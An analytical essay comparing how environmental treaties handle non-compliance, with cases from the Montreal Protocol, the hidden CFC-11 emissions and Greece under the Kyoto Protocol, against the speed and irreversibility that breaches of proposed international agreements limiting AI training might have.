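# Speed and irreversibility in treaty compliance: environmental shortfalls and AI breaches compared

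## The dispute over speed and reversibility

Many environmental treaties have a non-compliance procedure, their own process, separate from the courts, for examining a party that may have missed an obligation. Typically a committee reads the party's reported data, asks for an explanation and recommends a next step. The approach is mostly facilitative, meaning that the party gets advice, money or a timetable for returning to compliance before anyone considers a penalty. It is also slow. Governments usually report once a year, and many more months can pass before the treaty body issues a finding, a formal decision on whether the party is in breach.

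Researchers have recently drafted international agreements to limit AI development, but governments have adopted none of them. Some authors recommend environmental treaties as a model, while others doubt that the model fits. When a party exceeds its emissions limit, the excess adds slowly to an existing stock, and the party can partly make up for it later. A breach of an AI agreement may be over within weeks and leave behind something that nobody can take back.

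### What an AI agreement would limit

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The trained model consists of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. A compute threshold is a limit in FLOP above which an agreement requires monitoring of a training run or forbids it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such thresholds. The draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. It would ban new runs above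 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The upper limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took roughly four times as much. Inspectors could in principle check compliance with such limits by counting chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) names unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as the two main types of violation that inspectors would have to detect. An unauthorised training run may take place inside a known data centre. Stealing or publishing model weights is a further kind of breach, and it involves no training.

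### The timing condition

Detection time runs from the start of a breach until another party or the treaty body learns of it. Decision time runs from detection to the finding, and response time from the finding until measures take effect. The point of no return is the moment after which no available measure can restore the situation before the breach. A finding can prevent the harm only if:

*detection time + decision time + response time < time from the start of the breach to the point of no return*

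In a hypothetical case, a country may produce 100 tonnes of a regulated chemical a year but produces 110. The excess appears in the national report eighteen months after it began, the treaty committee takes another twelve months, and the correction starts six months after that. By then, three years have passed and the excess totals 30 tonnes. The country can offset it by producing 90 tonnes a year for the next three years. The excess will have harmed the atmosphere in the meantime, and some of that damage will last. Still, a finding would have been useful at any point in those first three years.

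A hypothetical laboratory starts a forbidden six-week training run, and a rival's intelligence service notices on day 10, which is an optimistic assumption. That leaves 32 days. If inspectors need a week to reach the site and switch off the chips, the treaty body has 25 days to hear both sides and decide. A committee that took twelve months, as in the factory's case, would issue its finding about eleven months after the run ended. If yearly reports were the only means of detection, nobody would have reason to look until long after the end of the run.

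An AI breach may still be reversible after the training run ends. If the only copy of the weights is on a machine that inspectors control, they can delete it. But copying a file is much quicker than training a model, and it is hard to prove that no other copy exists. The condition also covers only prevention. A finding that comes too late to stop one breach may still deter the next or justify sanctions.

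*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the closest published counterpart to the condition, using an economic model of two countries that pause AI development together. One country starts six months behind. If it secretly continued development, it would need twelve months to catch the paused leader, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. The leader has to discover the advance and respond within that time, which in the model means restarting its own development.

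The deadline in Gan's model gets shorter during the pause. Computing capacity keeps doubling every six months, so a secret advance that starts later goes faster. After 24 months of pause, the catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.74. Gan calculates that once it drops below 6.89 months, which happens after 18.9 months in the example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones that date to month 31.8, while doubling it makes cooperation unsupportable from the first day. These figures come from an illustrative scenario with assumed national payoffs, and Gan does not offer them as estimates. The more robust result is that a procedure that is fast enough when an agreement begins may be too slow two years later.

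Either a faster procedure or a later point of no return could meet the condition. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets a goal for verification of making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. For the hypothetical laboratory, this would turn six weeks into more than eleven years, giving even an environmental committee time to respond. Scher and colleagues discuss the same quantity as "breakout time", the time between a group deciding to build a superintelligence and succeeding. They think scrapping existing chips and the factories that make them might extend it to a decade or more. They decided against this because it would also end the safe uses of AI and because they trust that monitoring can be enough.

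Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a run at the permitted limit and is starting to build the facilities. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends that parties give four months' notice before withdrawing. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had a notice period of four months or less.

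### Three senses of "irreversible"

The point of no return depends on what people mean by a return, and the word "irreversible" covers at least three situations.

A change is physically irreversible if no measure can restore the earlier state. The extinction of a species is the obvious environmental example. The release of an AI model's weights is nearly irreversible once thousands of people have downloaded them.

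Damage can be irreversible in practice because nobody will pay to undo it. Machines can draw carbon dioxide out of the air, for example, but no government would accept the price of removing the whole surplus. Scher and colleagues describe something similar for AI. Once a model exists that is dangerous merely to run, an agreement has to control inference (running the model) as well as training, which requires far more intrusive measures. They conclude that governments must stop before anyone has trained such a model.

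A breach is irreversible in the sense of advantage when the violator keeps a lead that others cannot take away. Gan's deadline fits this sense because, in that model, it marks the point after which the other country can no longer recover its position.

A breach may be irreversible in only one of these senses. If inspectors find a forbidden model and destroy every copy, they restore the physical state, but some advantage remains because the engineers still know which methods worked and could repeat the run more cheaply. After an accidental leak of weights, nobody can retrieve the files, but the company that lost them has gained nothing and has probably helped its competitors. Deleting weights would be a sensible remedy for the physical problem but would do less to remove the advantage, which calls for something like extra monitoring of the violator or compensation for the other parties.

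Several writers point out that climate change is irreversible too. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, observes that both debates revolve around a point of no return: tipping points in the climate and self-improving systems in AI. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in *Resources*, the magazine of an American environmental economics institute, treats both risks as global and possibly irreversible. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, calls a loss of human control over AI irreversible in a stronger sense than even severe climate change.

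These comparisons concern the whole problem, but a compliance procedure deals with single breaches. Thirty tonnes from one factory will not cause a tipping point, because the danger comes from the combined emissions of many sources over decades. If those who fear superintelligence are right, a single training run could do all the damage by itself. But if most forbidden runs would only produce a model slightly better than those already in use, they differ much less from the factory's breach. How fast a procedure needs to be therefore depends partly on an unsettled question about AI risk, which cannot be resolved through treaty design.

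### Who argues what

Few authors directly compare the compliance procedures of the two fields. Most published comparisons are about making rules, including how quickly governments can agree, how broad a treaty should be and how a party may leave. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals, as evidence that international control of AI is not an outlandish idea. His list of differences between past treaties and the AI case includes the money at stake but not the speed of a breach. He compares a market of about $10 billion for the ozone-depleting chemicals at the time with a stock market value of $4 trillion for the chipmaker Nvidia alone. Finke also examines the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol, but for their exit clauses.

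The view that AI moves too fast for environmental models is common but seldom developed in detail. The *Resources* essay places the greatest climate risks decades or centuries ahead and the feared AI catastrophes within the next several years. Josephine Schwab, a governance researcher, writes in *Governing the Unprecedented* that AI may compress decades of risk into a few training cycles. An opinion piece on the sustainability platform illuminem warns that AI governance must avoid the delays of climate litigation. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, a comparison of AI summits with climate conferences, notes that the Paris commitments have failed to avert warming.

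These points concern how soon the technology becomes dangerous or how slowly courts and conferences work, but they do not show that a treaty committee must be slow. The view has better support in a drafting choice by Scher and colleagues. They took their dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention instead of an environmental treaty and shortened its deadline for a reply to a matter of days, reasoning that digital developments spread quickly.

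Supporters of the environmental model are mostly interested in its structure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that Maas and Villalobos recommend a framework convention for AI, a broad treaty that later protocols fill in, and that Cass-Beggs and others propose one with nine potential protocols. The UN climate convention is the best-known treaty of this type. Stilinovic, Bailo and Hutchinson (2025), in *AI is moving fast*, also look to climate policy for lessons on keeping AI in check. *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026), published in the Australian policy journal Pearls and Irritations, argues for such an agreement but concedes that the speed and scale of the AI transformation seem unmatched.

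The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) recounts the history of the European Union's carbon market. When the market opened in 2005, the EU issued too many permits and the price crashed. Regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have since fallen by roughly 47%. This is a fair argument for starting imperfectly and correcting later, because the early surplus of permits did limited damage. But a compute threshold that was too generous at first might not leave time for a correction.

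A narrower claim, that slow and cooperative procedures still suit most lapses, has a good case but no prominent advocate. Most breaches of an AI agreement would probably be routine, such as a late declaration, a miscounted shipment of chips or a broken camera in a data centre. The government responsible may need technical help more than a penalty, and little is lost if the matter takes a few months. Even under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a dispute begins with a request for clarification. But a hidden stock of chips and a miscounted shipment can look the same on paper, so whoever receives the first report has to choose between the slow procedure and a faster one before knowing which kind of breach it is.

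Other authors emphasise prevention, so that less depends on any finding. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under a control regime. They think this looks feasible inside monitored facilities, since in the worst case the operator can cut the power to all the chips from a single point. Schwab draws a similar conclusion from the ozone treaty, which she credits with acting before the damage became irreversible, and calls for licences before a model's release. In a later exchange with readers, she suggested legally binding capability benchmarks that a model would have to meet before release, but admitted that the pace of development makes them hard to set.

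Prevention also becomes harder over time. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a violator would need about one twenty-seventh as much after three years and could hide the hardware in a much smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the other controls do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise describes preventing violations indefinitely as probably unviable, and predicts that societies will eventually need defences against the models themselves.

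Even a regime that relies on prevention will sometimes need a finding on compliance, and probably more often as it ages. Chatham House, the London policy institute, advises governments to settle the general terms of compliance and enforcement in a draft treaty that is ready to adopt after a crisis. It cites as precedent the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, whose full text existed years before it was politically possible to adopt it. Such preparation saves time in adopting rules and perhaps some in applying them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists, among the challenges still open, how parties should respond when they discover that one of them is seriously violating the agreement.

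## How the ozone treaty dealt with reported and hidden overshoots

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Manufacturers first replaced many of them with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage, and later with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but warm the climate. Each party has a yearly limit for each group of chemicals, and the limits fall on a fixed schedule. Most limits apply to "consumption", which means production plus imports minus exports.

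Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, recounts that the United States proposed an elaborate non-compliance procedure near the end of the treaty negotiations, and that some Europeans saw this as a tactical manoeuvre. The negotiators agreed on a short article that left the details for later. The parties adopted a provisional procedure in 1990 and a final one in 1992. When Victor wrote, no other major environmental treaty had such a procedure in operation. Several had formal dispute settlement, but no government had ever used it.

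### From an overshoot to a finding

A case can begin with a written complaint from another party, a party's own admission that it cannot comply, or a query from the treaty's secretariat about the data that governments send in. It then goes to the Implementation Committee, ten countries that the parties elect for two years. The committee tries to settle the matter amicably and makes recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, the yearly assembly of all member governments, which is the only body that can issue a finding.

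The procedure, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, has few deadlines. After a complaint, the secretariat has two weeks to inform the accused party, which then has three months to reply, or longer if circumstances require. The committee normally meets twice a year, and governments must have its report six weeks before their own meeting. These steps would take about five months even if nobody had to wait for a meeting. The committee may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. In July 2026 an official told members that, as far as he knew, the committee had never done so, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026).

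Most cases start from the yearly data, so the delay depends largely on the calendar. A country that exceeds its limit for 2024 might report its figures on 30 September 2025, nine months after the year ends. The Meeting of the Parties takes place in early November. The committee may recommend a finding that same autumn, or ask for more information and return to the case a year later.

| Time elapsed until | Excess on 1 January 2024 | Excess on 31 December 2024 |
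|---|---|---|
| Data arrive (30 September 2025) | 21 months | 9 months |
| Finding in the same autumn | 22 months | 10 months |
| Finding one year later | 34 months | 22 months |

The January figures are a worst case, because the limit covers a whole year. A country that imports too much in January can still import less in later months, and it breaks the rule only when its total for the year passes the limit. Other governments cannot tell when that happened, because they see only the annual total.

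In 2024, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines consumed HFCs equivalent to 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a limit of 25,280. The parties declared it in breach in November 2025, at the first meeting where they could do so. They also rejected its first plan of action, under which it would have returned to compliance only by 2035.

Israel's case took a year longer. It reported 4.33 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs for 2024, against a limit of 1.60. (An ODP-tonne is the amount of a chemical that does as much damage to ozone as one tonne of CFC-11.) In November 2023, during the war, the government had lifted its import limits for defence and medical uses. It explained the excess in a letter of 30 September 2025, but had no plan of action ready. The Ozone Secretariat records that the committee therefore gave it until 31 March 2026 to submit one. Israel sent the plan a day early, the committee discussed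 it in July, and a draft decision went to the Meeting of the Parties in November 2026. The parties could have ruled a year earlier, as they did for Saint Vincent. A finding in November 2026 would come 34 months after the start of 2024.

By then the overshoot had ended. Israel's emergency order had expired on 28 October 2025, and the country consumed only 0.47 ODP-tonnes that year. The plan of March 2026 promised compliance for 2025, a year that had already ended.

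Israel also made up for part of its excess, perhaps unintentionally. Its consumption in 2025 was 1.175 ODP-tonnes below the limit, which offsets about 43% of the 2.73 tonnes by which it exceeded the limit in 2024. The draft decision does not require it to offset the rest. A party returns to compliance by meeting the current year's limit, even if the earlier excess is still in the atmosphere. Saint Vincent's plan is even more lenient. The country stayed well below its limit in 2025, but the plan allows it 36,002 tonnes in 2026, which is 10,722 above the limit and would more than cancel the 2025 saving.

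Much of the delay is spent establishing whether an overshoot happened. Six of the countries that the secretariat had earlier identified as possibly in breach, including Sri Lanka and Uganda, turned out to comply once their governments corrected their data. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Morocco turned out to comply after a revision of their baselines, the past consumption from which the treaty calculates a country's limits. The parties declared Zambia in breach in November 2025. Four months later, its government corrected its data, explaining that it had counted refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients separately, and the committee closed the case. With less time for questions, the committee would probably make more mistakes of this kind.

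Other delays have no such benefit. At the beginning of 2026, five of the committee's ten seats were empty, and the parties had to hold an extraordinary meeting on 14 July to fill them. The committee held its first session of the year four days later. By then Cabo Verde, whose reported HFC consumption for 2024 was almost three times its limit, had not answered a letter from April or a reminder from June, and the committee could only ask again.

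The slowest case on the committee's agenda is North Korea's. It exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019, and in 2020 the parties noted the breach and a plan to return to compliance by 2023. The country met the plan's targets in 2020 and 2022 and missed them trivially in 2021, reporting consumption of 58.03 ODP-tonnes against the 58.00 allowed. But it exceeded the targets again in 2023 and broke the treaty's own limits in 2024. After several warnings, the parties suspended all HCFC trade with it in November 2025. They had never used so severe a measure before, and it came almost seven years after the original breach began.

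There was little trade to suspend. No party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021, and a few had reported small imports from it. The North Korean government called the suspension unacceptable and blamed UN sanctions for depriving it of the technical and financial help its plan depended on. The committee responded in July 2026 by asking for a summary of the sanctions and a study of whether an online workshop would be feasible. A faster finding would not have given the committee any better means of changing North Korea's behaviour, so speed is only part of the difficulty.

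### Russia's advance warning

The procedure had its first serious test in 1995. Industrialised countries had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by the beginning of 1996, with small exemptions for essential uses. The post-Soviet economies were in crisis, and on 26 May 1995 the head of the Russian government sent the treaty's members an official message about the difficulties. Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine also stated jointly that they might fail to meet their obligations. The committee treated the joint statement as a formal admission under the procedure.

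Until then the committee had dealt mostly with missing reports. Victor counts 16 cases in which it invited governments to explain why they had persistently failed to send data. Four did not cooperate, but half of those questioned brought some figures to the meeting or sent them shortly before. The committee had no experience with a large industrial country that could not meet the treaty's limits. Werksman's *Compliance and Transition* (1996) describes Russia as a major supplier of the controlled chemicals to countries inside and outside the treaty, so its compliance affected a whole region.

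The Meeting of the Parties took up the case in Vienna on 5–7 December 1995, a little over six months after the message. Its decision, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, recorded that Russia was still complying but that the parties expected it to be in breach in 1996. Russia could keep exporting the chemicals only to certain former Soviet republics, including Belarus and Ukraine, and had to ensure that they were not re-exported to other countries. The parties recommended international aid and required annual progress reports. If questions arose about the reports, payments would depend on settling them with the committee. Russia also had to send further details by the end of January 1996, for an extra committee meeting in the first quarter.

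The other governments knew of the breach seven months before it began, so detection time in the timing condition was negative. They could decide how to respond while Russia was still complying. The parties made the formal finding in 1996 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/25*, where they also acknowledged considerable progress.

The early decision did not prevent the breach, and nobody had expected it to. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, Russia consumed 13,955 ODP-tonnes in 1996, none of it for exempted uses. In 1998 Russia still believed that the situation would last at least through 2000. A single year's figure allows only a rough estimate of how much Russia consumed while the breach was tolerated. If consumption had fallen in equal steps from the 1996 level to zero in 2001, the total over five years would have been about 42,000 ODP-tonnes, almost 10,000 times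 Israel's HCFC consumption in 2024.

In return, the other parties received information and some control over where the chemicals went. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/31* shows that Russia supplied details of its 1996 trade, including suppliers, recipient countries and delivery conditions, and that some of the countries it named added clarifications. The parties might have lost this cooperation if they had responded more harshly. A harsher response might also have achieved little, because Russia made its own CFCs and a trade ban alone could not have closed its factories.

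Money probably mattered more than patience. Russia did not count as a developing country, so it had no access to the treaty's own aid fund. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, offered to pay for converting industry on condition that the committee approved each country's plan. Victor concludes more generally that the committee's direct influence was visible only where a party could comply fairly easily, and that for developing countries funding was more important than the committee's questions. In Mauritania's case, the threat of losing money over missing data was enough to produce almost immediate results.

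Russia's case is also the most favourable for a slow procedure. The government announced the breach in advance, had no wish to hide the factories, and needed something the other parties could provide. A government that secretly trains a forbidden AI model would have none of these reasons to come forward.

### The hidden production of CFC-11

Victor noticed in 1996 that the committee's work on data consisted almost entirely of pursuing missing reports, and that it gave little attention to whether the reports it received were correct. This weakness became important much later. If a factory hides its output from its own government, the national report will list that output as zero, and the country will appear to the committee to be in full compliance.

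A hidden overshoot occurred with CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the ban had also covered developing countries since 2010. But several research groups measure the gas in the air independently of government reports. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports, based on measurements from remote stations around the world, that the concentration fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012 and then at only about half that rate.

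Two further observations suggested that the decline had slowed because of new emissions, rather than a natural cause such as a change in the winds that carry CFC-11 up to where sunlight destroys it. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50%, which suggested a new source in the north, because air takes about a year to mix across the equator. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, the concentration of CFC-11 also began to rise and fall with that of other industrial gases.

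With a simple model, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had increased by 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000. More detailed simulations also showed an increase, but one that might be up to 50% smaller, because changes in the upper atmosphere could explain part of the slowdown. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators did not seem to explain the increase, so the team concluded that someone was probably making the gas again. *Global nations commit to protect climate and ozone layer* (Shrestha, 2019) likewise dates the unexpected emissions to after 2012 and their discovery to 2018, so detection took more than five years.

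The yearly amount was close to what Russia had declared for 1996. The comparison is inexact because the Russian figure covers consumption of several chemicals, while the later estimate covers emissions of one gas. Still, the parties prepared for the Russian overshoot before it began, while the other went unnoticed for years because nobody reported it.

The 2018 study could not identify a country with certainty. A formal complaint requires evidence about a particular party, and measurements on remote islands show only that global emissions are too high. That July, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, reported in *Blowing It* that foam manufacturers in China had admitted using CFC-11. In November, the Meeting of the Parties asked its scientific panels for more information.

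Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. They used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations that receive air from the Chinese mainland when the wind blows from that direction. They combined these measurements with weather models to work out which regions the polluted air had passed over. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes. Most of this increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

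This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The source of the rest is less certain, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable station nearby. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in the other regions they could observe, but these excluded most of the developing world.

The emissions then fell quickly. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka and colleagues (2021) reported that global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019. This brought them to about 52,000 tonnes, similar to the 2008–2012 average, and most of what remained presumably came from old equipment and foam. A companion study, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021), found that annual CFC-11 emissions from that region were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes lower than in 2014–2017. Emissions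 of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had declined there a year or two earlier, which supports the view that production had stopped.

Emissions fell before the treaty body had issued a finding against any party. Publicity and inspections by the Chinese authorities are the most likely explanation, although the atmospheric studies cannot establish the cause. Detection was slow, but once scientists had published the evidence, the excess emissions disappeared within about two years, without the non-compliance procedure having to be completed.

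Independent measurement has since become a regular topic at the treaty's meetings, but the gaps remain. In November 2026 the parties discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release mainly as a by-product of making an HCFC. Measured emissions are still higher than the reported figures suggest. The Ozone Secretariat reports that governments agreed to encourage the voluntary sharing of estimates based on measurements and asked for more scientific analysis. They could not agree on the arrangements for additional monitoring stations in regions that have few. The treaty's aid fund has, however, set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects and $1.8 million to operate three planned stations.

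### How much of an excess remains

CFC-11 stays in the air until it drifts high enough for ultraviolet light to break it apart. A simple equation describes the amount in the atmosphere:

*yearly change in the stock = yearly emissions − stock ÷ lifetime*

The lifetime is the average time a molecule survives. If it is 50 years, about one fiftieth of the stock disappears each year. In the late 2010s the atmosphere held very roughly 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, so about 100,000 tonnes disappeared each year. With emissions of 52,000 tonnes a year, the stock would shrink by 48,000 tonnes a year, and another 13,000 tonnes of annual emissions would slow the decline to 35,000 tonnes a year.

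Detection was slow partly because one year's illegal emissions amounted to about a quarter of one percent of the gas already in the air. Scientists could hardly see so small an amount in a single year's measurements, so they had to wait until several years of slower decline stood out from natural variation.

They also show how long an excess lasts. After *t* years, the share of a one-time emission that remains is e^(−*t*/lifetime), where e is about 2.718. The result depends only moderately on the exact lifetime:

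| Assumed lifetime | Remaining after 10 years | Remaining after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 80% | 33% |
| 50 years | 82% | 37% |
| 60 years | 85% | 43% |

With the middle value, about 10,600 of the 13,000 tonnes from one year would remain after 10 years, half after 35 years, and 4,800 after 50 years. If the excess continued at this rate from 2013 through 2018, the atmosphere would contain about 73,500 extra tonnes by the end of 2018. Of these, about 60,000 would remain after 10 years and 27,000 after 50 years.

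This calculation includes only gas that has already escaped. Insulating foam holds much of its CFC-11 for decades and releases it gradually or when somebody demolishes the building. Montzka and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the unreported production had added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the gas stored in such products. Even the lower figure exceeds the 73,500 tonnes calculated above. The breach will therefore keep causing emissions after production has stopped, and their eventual size is very uncertain.

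The effect on the ozone layer nevertheless appears small, provided that production has really ended. According to *Climate action whose time is here*, a 2026 opinion piece in The New Indian Express, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. In *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, Dhomse, Feng and colleagues (2019) simulated how the new emissions might change the Antarctic date. The emissions up to then had made little difference, but ten years of production for foam would delay recovery by a few years, and continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would delay it by well over a decade. The 2021 measurements suggest that the actual delay will be nearer the lower end of this range.

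Such a breach can be called recoverable in that the atmosphere will eventually return to the state it would have reached anyway. But the country responsible can do little to speed this up, since there is no practical way to collect CFC-11 from the open air. For a chemical with a limit above zero, a country can compensate by consuming less in later years, as Israel partly did. If a country emitted 13,000 tonnes too much of a gas with a 50-year lifetime and cut its emissions by the same amount ten years later, the atmosphere would then hold about 2,400 tonnes less of the gas than if neither had happened, because some of the excess would already have decayed. Once the limit is zero, a country cannot produce less than the limit, so it can compensate only by recovering the gas from old foam and equipment and destroying it before it escapes.

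Compensation also does not undo the harm done in the intervening years. More ultraviolet light causes some additional skin cancers, and a lower stock of ozone-depleting chemicals in 2040 does not help someone who fell ill in 2030.

The strongest reason to tolerate a slow procedure is that the harm from waiting grows gradually. Each additional year of hidden CFC-11 production would have added about 13,000 tonnes of emissions and left some more gas in foam. Discovery before 2018 would have prevented more of this harm, but intervention would still have been useful at any later date. This argument depends on the size of the breach as well as on the chemistry. At the 67,000 tonnes a year that Dhomse and colleagues considered, more than 300,000 tonnes would have entered the air during the same five-year delay in detection.

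## Faster procedures inside environmental treaties

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 addition to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), has a committee that issues findings itself, unlike the ozone treaty. In 2008 the committee took less than four months to suspend a country's right to trade carbon. Two other environmental treaties allow a response before anyone has decided whether a party is in breach. Under the Aarhus Convention, an official can intervene within days for campaigners who face threats. The Cartagena Protocol requires governments to warn other countries as soon as they learn that a genetically modified organism may be spreading across a border.

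### Kyoto's two branches

The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, first for 2008–2012 and then for 2013–2020. The UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) splits the Protocol's 20-member Compliance Committee into two branches of ten. The facilitative branch advises countries, helps them find money and technical assistance, and is supposed to warn those heading for a breach. The enforcement branch decides whether an industrialised country has broken its emission limit, the rules for measuring and reporting emissions, or the conditions for carbon trading.

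Members of the enforcement branch need legal experience and serve as individuals, whereas the seats on the ozone committee belong to countries. The branch's members try to reach consensus, but three quarters of those voting can decide, provided that majority includes most of the members from industrialised countries and most of those from developing ones. A country can appeal to the yearly assembly of governments only if the decision concerns its emission limit and it claims the process was unfair. The decision stands during the appeal, and overturning it takes a three-quarters majority in the assembly.

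Cases usually begin with an expert review team, a group of specialists who check a country's reports. A country can also raise a question about itself or about another country. The committee's chairs then have seven days to assign the question to a branch, according to the UNFCCC's *Rules of procedure of the Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol* (2022). After that, the enforcement branch follows one of two timetables:

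| Step | Ordinary limit | Expedited limit |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary examination | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Country's written submission | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Hearing, if the country wants one | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Preliminary finding | 4 weeks | no extra time |
| Country's reply | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Final decision | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Total | 35 weeks | 14 weeks |

The ordinary total of 35 weeks assumes that everyone uses all the available time and that the branch grants no extension, though it may grant one. The accused country's writing time accounts for 20 of those weeks. A country gains little by refusing to answer, since the branch can then finish in 27 weeks. On the expedited timetable, the preliminary finding is due within six weeks of the notice that opens the case, and a hearing can take place as late as the end of those six weeks.

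The expedited deadlines apply to eligibility for carbon trading. Under the Protocol, a country that emitted less than its limit could sell the difference, and countries could also earn credits by paying for projects abroad. To take part, a country needed a reliable system for estimating its emissions and an electronic registry to track its units, each worth one tonne. The deadlines were presumably shorter because errors could spread through the market. A country that underestimated its emissions could sell units it needed itself, and the buyers would use them to justify their own emissions.

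A third limit applies when reviewers want to adjust a country's emissions estimate and its government disagrees. The enforcement branch then has 12 weeks to decide.

Some of the committee's speed comes from its working rules. Members can make decisions electronically, as they did in 2008 when assigning cases, choosing experts and carrying out preliminary examinations. Every member has an alternate who votes when the member is absent. Since 2022, members have stayed in office until governments elect their successors, a rule that would have prevented the ozone committee's vacancies in 2026.

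Even the expedited procedure would be too slow for the hypothetical six-week training run, which left the treaty body 25 days to decide. Even if the accused government answered every letter the day it arrived, the branch's own steps could take six weeks. But these time limits are maximums, and an AI treaty could shorten them. Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments have accepted a much faster procedure for one kind of breach than for others, with the same judges.

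### Greece in 2008

Greece was the first country to lose its trading rights under the expedited procedure. In the first half of 2007, the Greek government moved the technical work on its emissions estimates from a contractor to the environment ministry. The estimates due on 15 April arrived on 23 November. The review team could not meet the staff taking over, and it doubted that the new arrangements would produce figures on time.

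The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) contains the decisions in the case, and the UNFCCC's later decisions complete the timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2007 | Committee receives the reviewers' question |
| 22 January 2008 | Enforcement branch decides to proceed |
| 26 February | Greece sends its written submission |
| 4–5 March | Hearing, with invited experts |
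| 6 March | Preliminary finding of non-compliance |
| 17 April | Final decision and suspension |
| 16 July | Greece submits a plan to fix the problem |
| 7 October | Branch rejects the plan as insufficient |
| 27 October | Greece sends a revised plan and asks for reinstatement |
| 13 November | Branch restores its trading rights |

The final decision came 108 days after the question, close to the 15-week maximum, which includes the week for assigning the case. The branch saved some time by holding the hearing and adopting the preliminary finding at one three-day meeting.

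The members were sure that Greece had been in breach when the reviewers finished their report, but they could not tell whether it still was. Greece described considerable progress at the hearing, and the invited experts thought only another visit to the country could settle the question. The branch suspended Greece anyway and left the government to prove that its new system worked. One of the nine members who took part in the final vote opposed the decision.

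Suspending Greece's rights on incomplete evidence was reasonable because the branch could easily reverse the suspension. If its members had waited for a new review before acting, they would have had nothing to decide, because that review found the Greek system fully operational. They restored the country's rights 17 days after it asked, as the UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) records.

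The suspension also took effect immediately. Trades passed through an electronic log run by the climate secretariat, so the treaty body could stop them without the Greek government's cooperation. Few treaties have this kind of control, and an AI agreement would have it only if someone other than the violator controlled something the violator needed, such as deliveries of new chips.

The remaining delays were outside the branch's fast timetable. Greece went 210 days without its trading rights, and it spent 83 of those waiting for a decision on its first plan. In response, the committee proposed a rule that the branch would try to assess such plans within four weeks, and governments adopted it that year.

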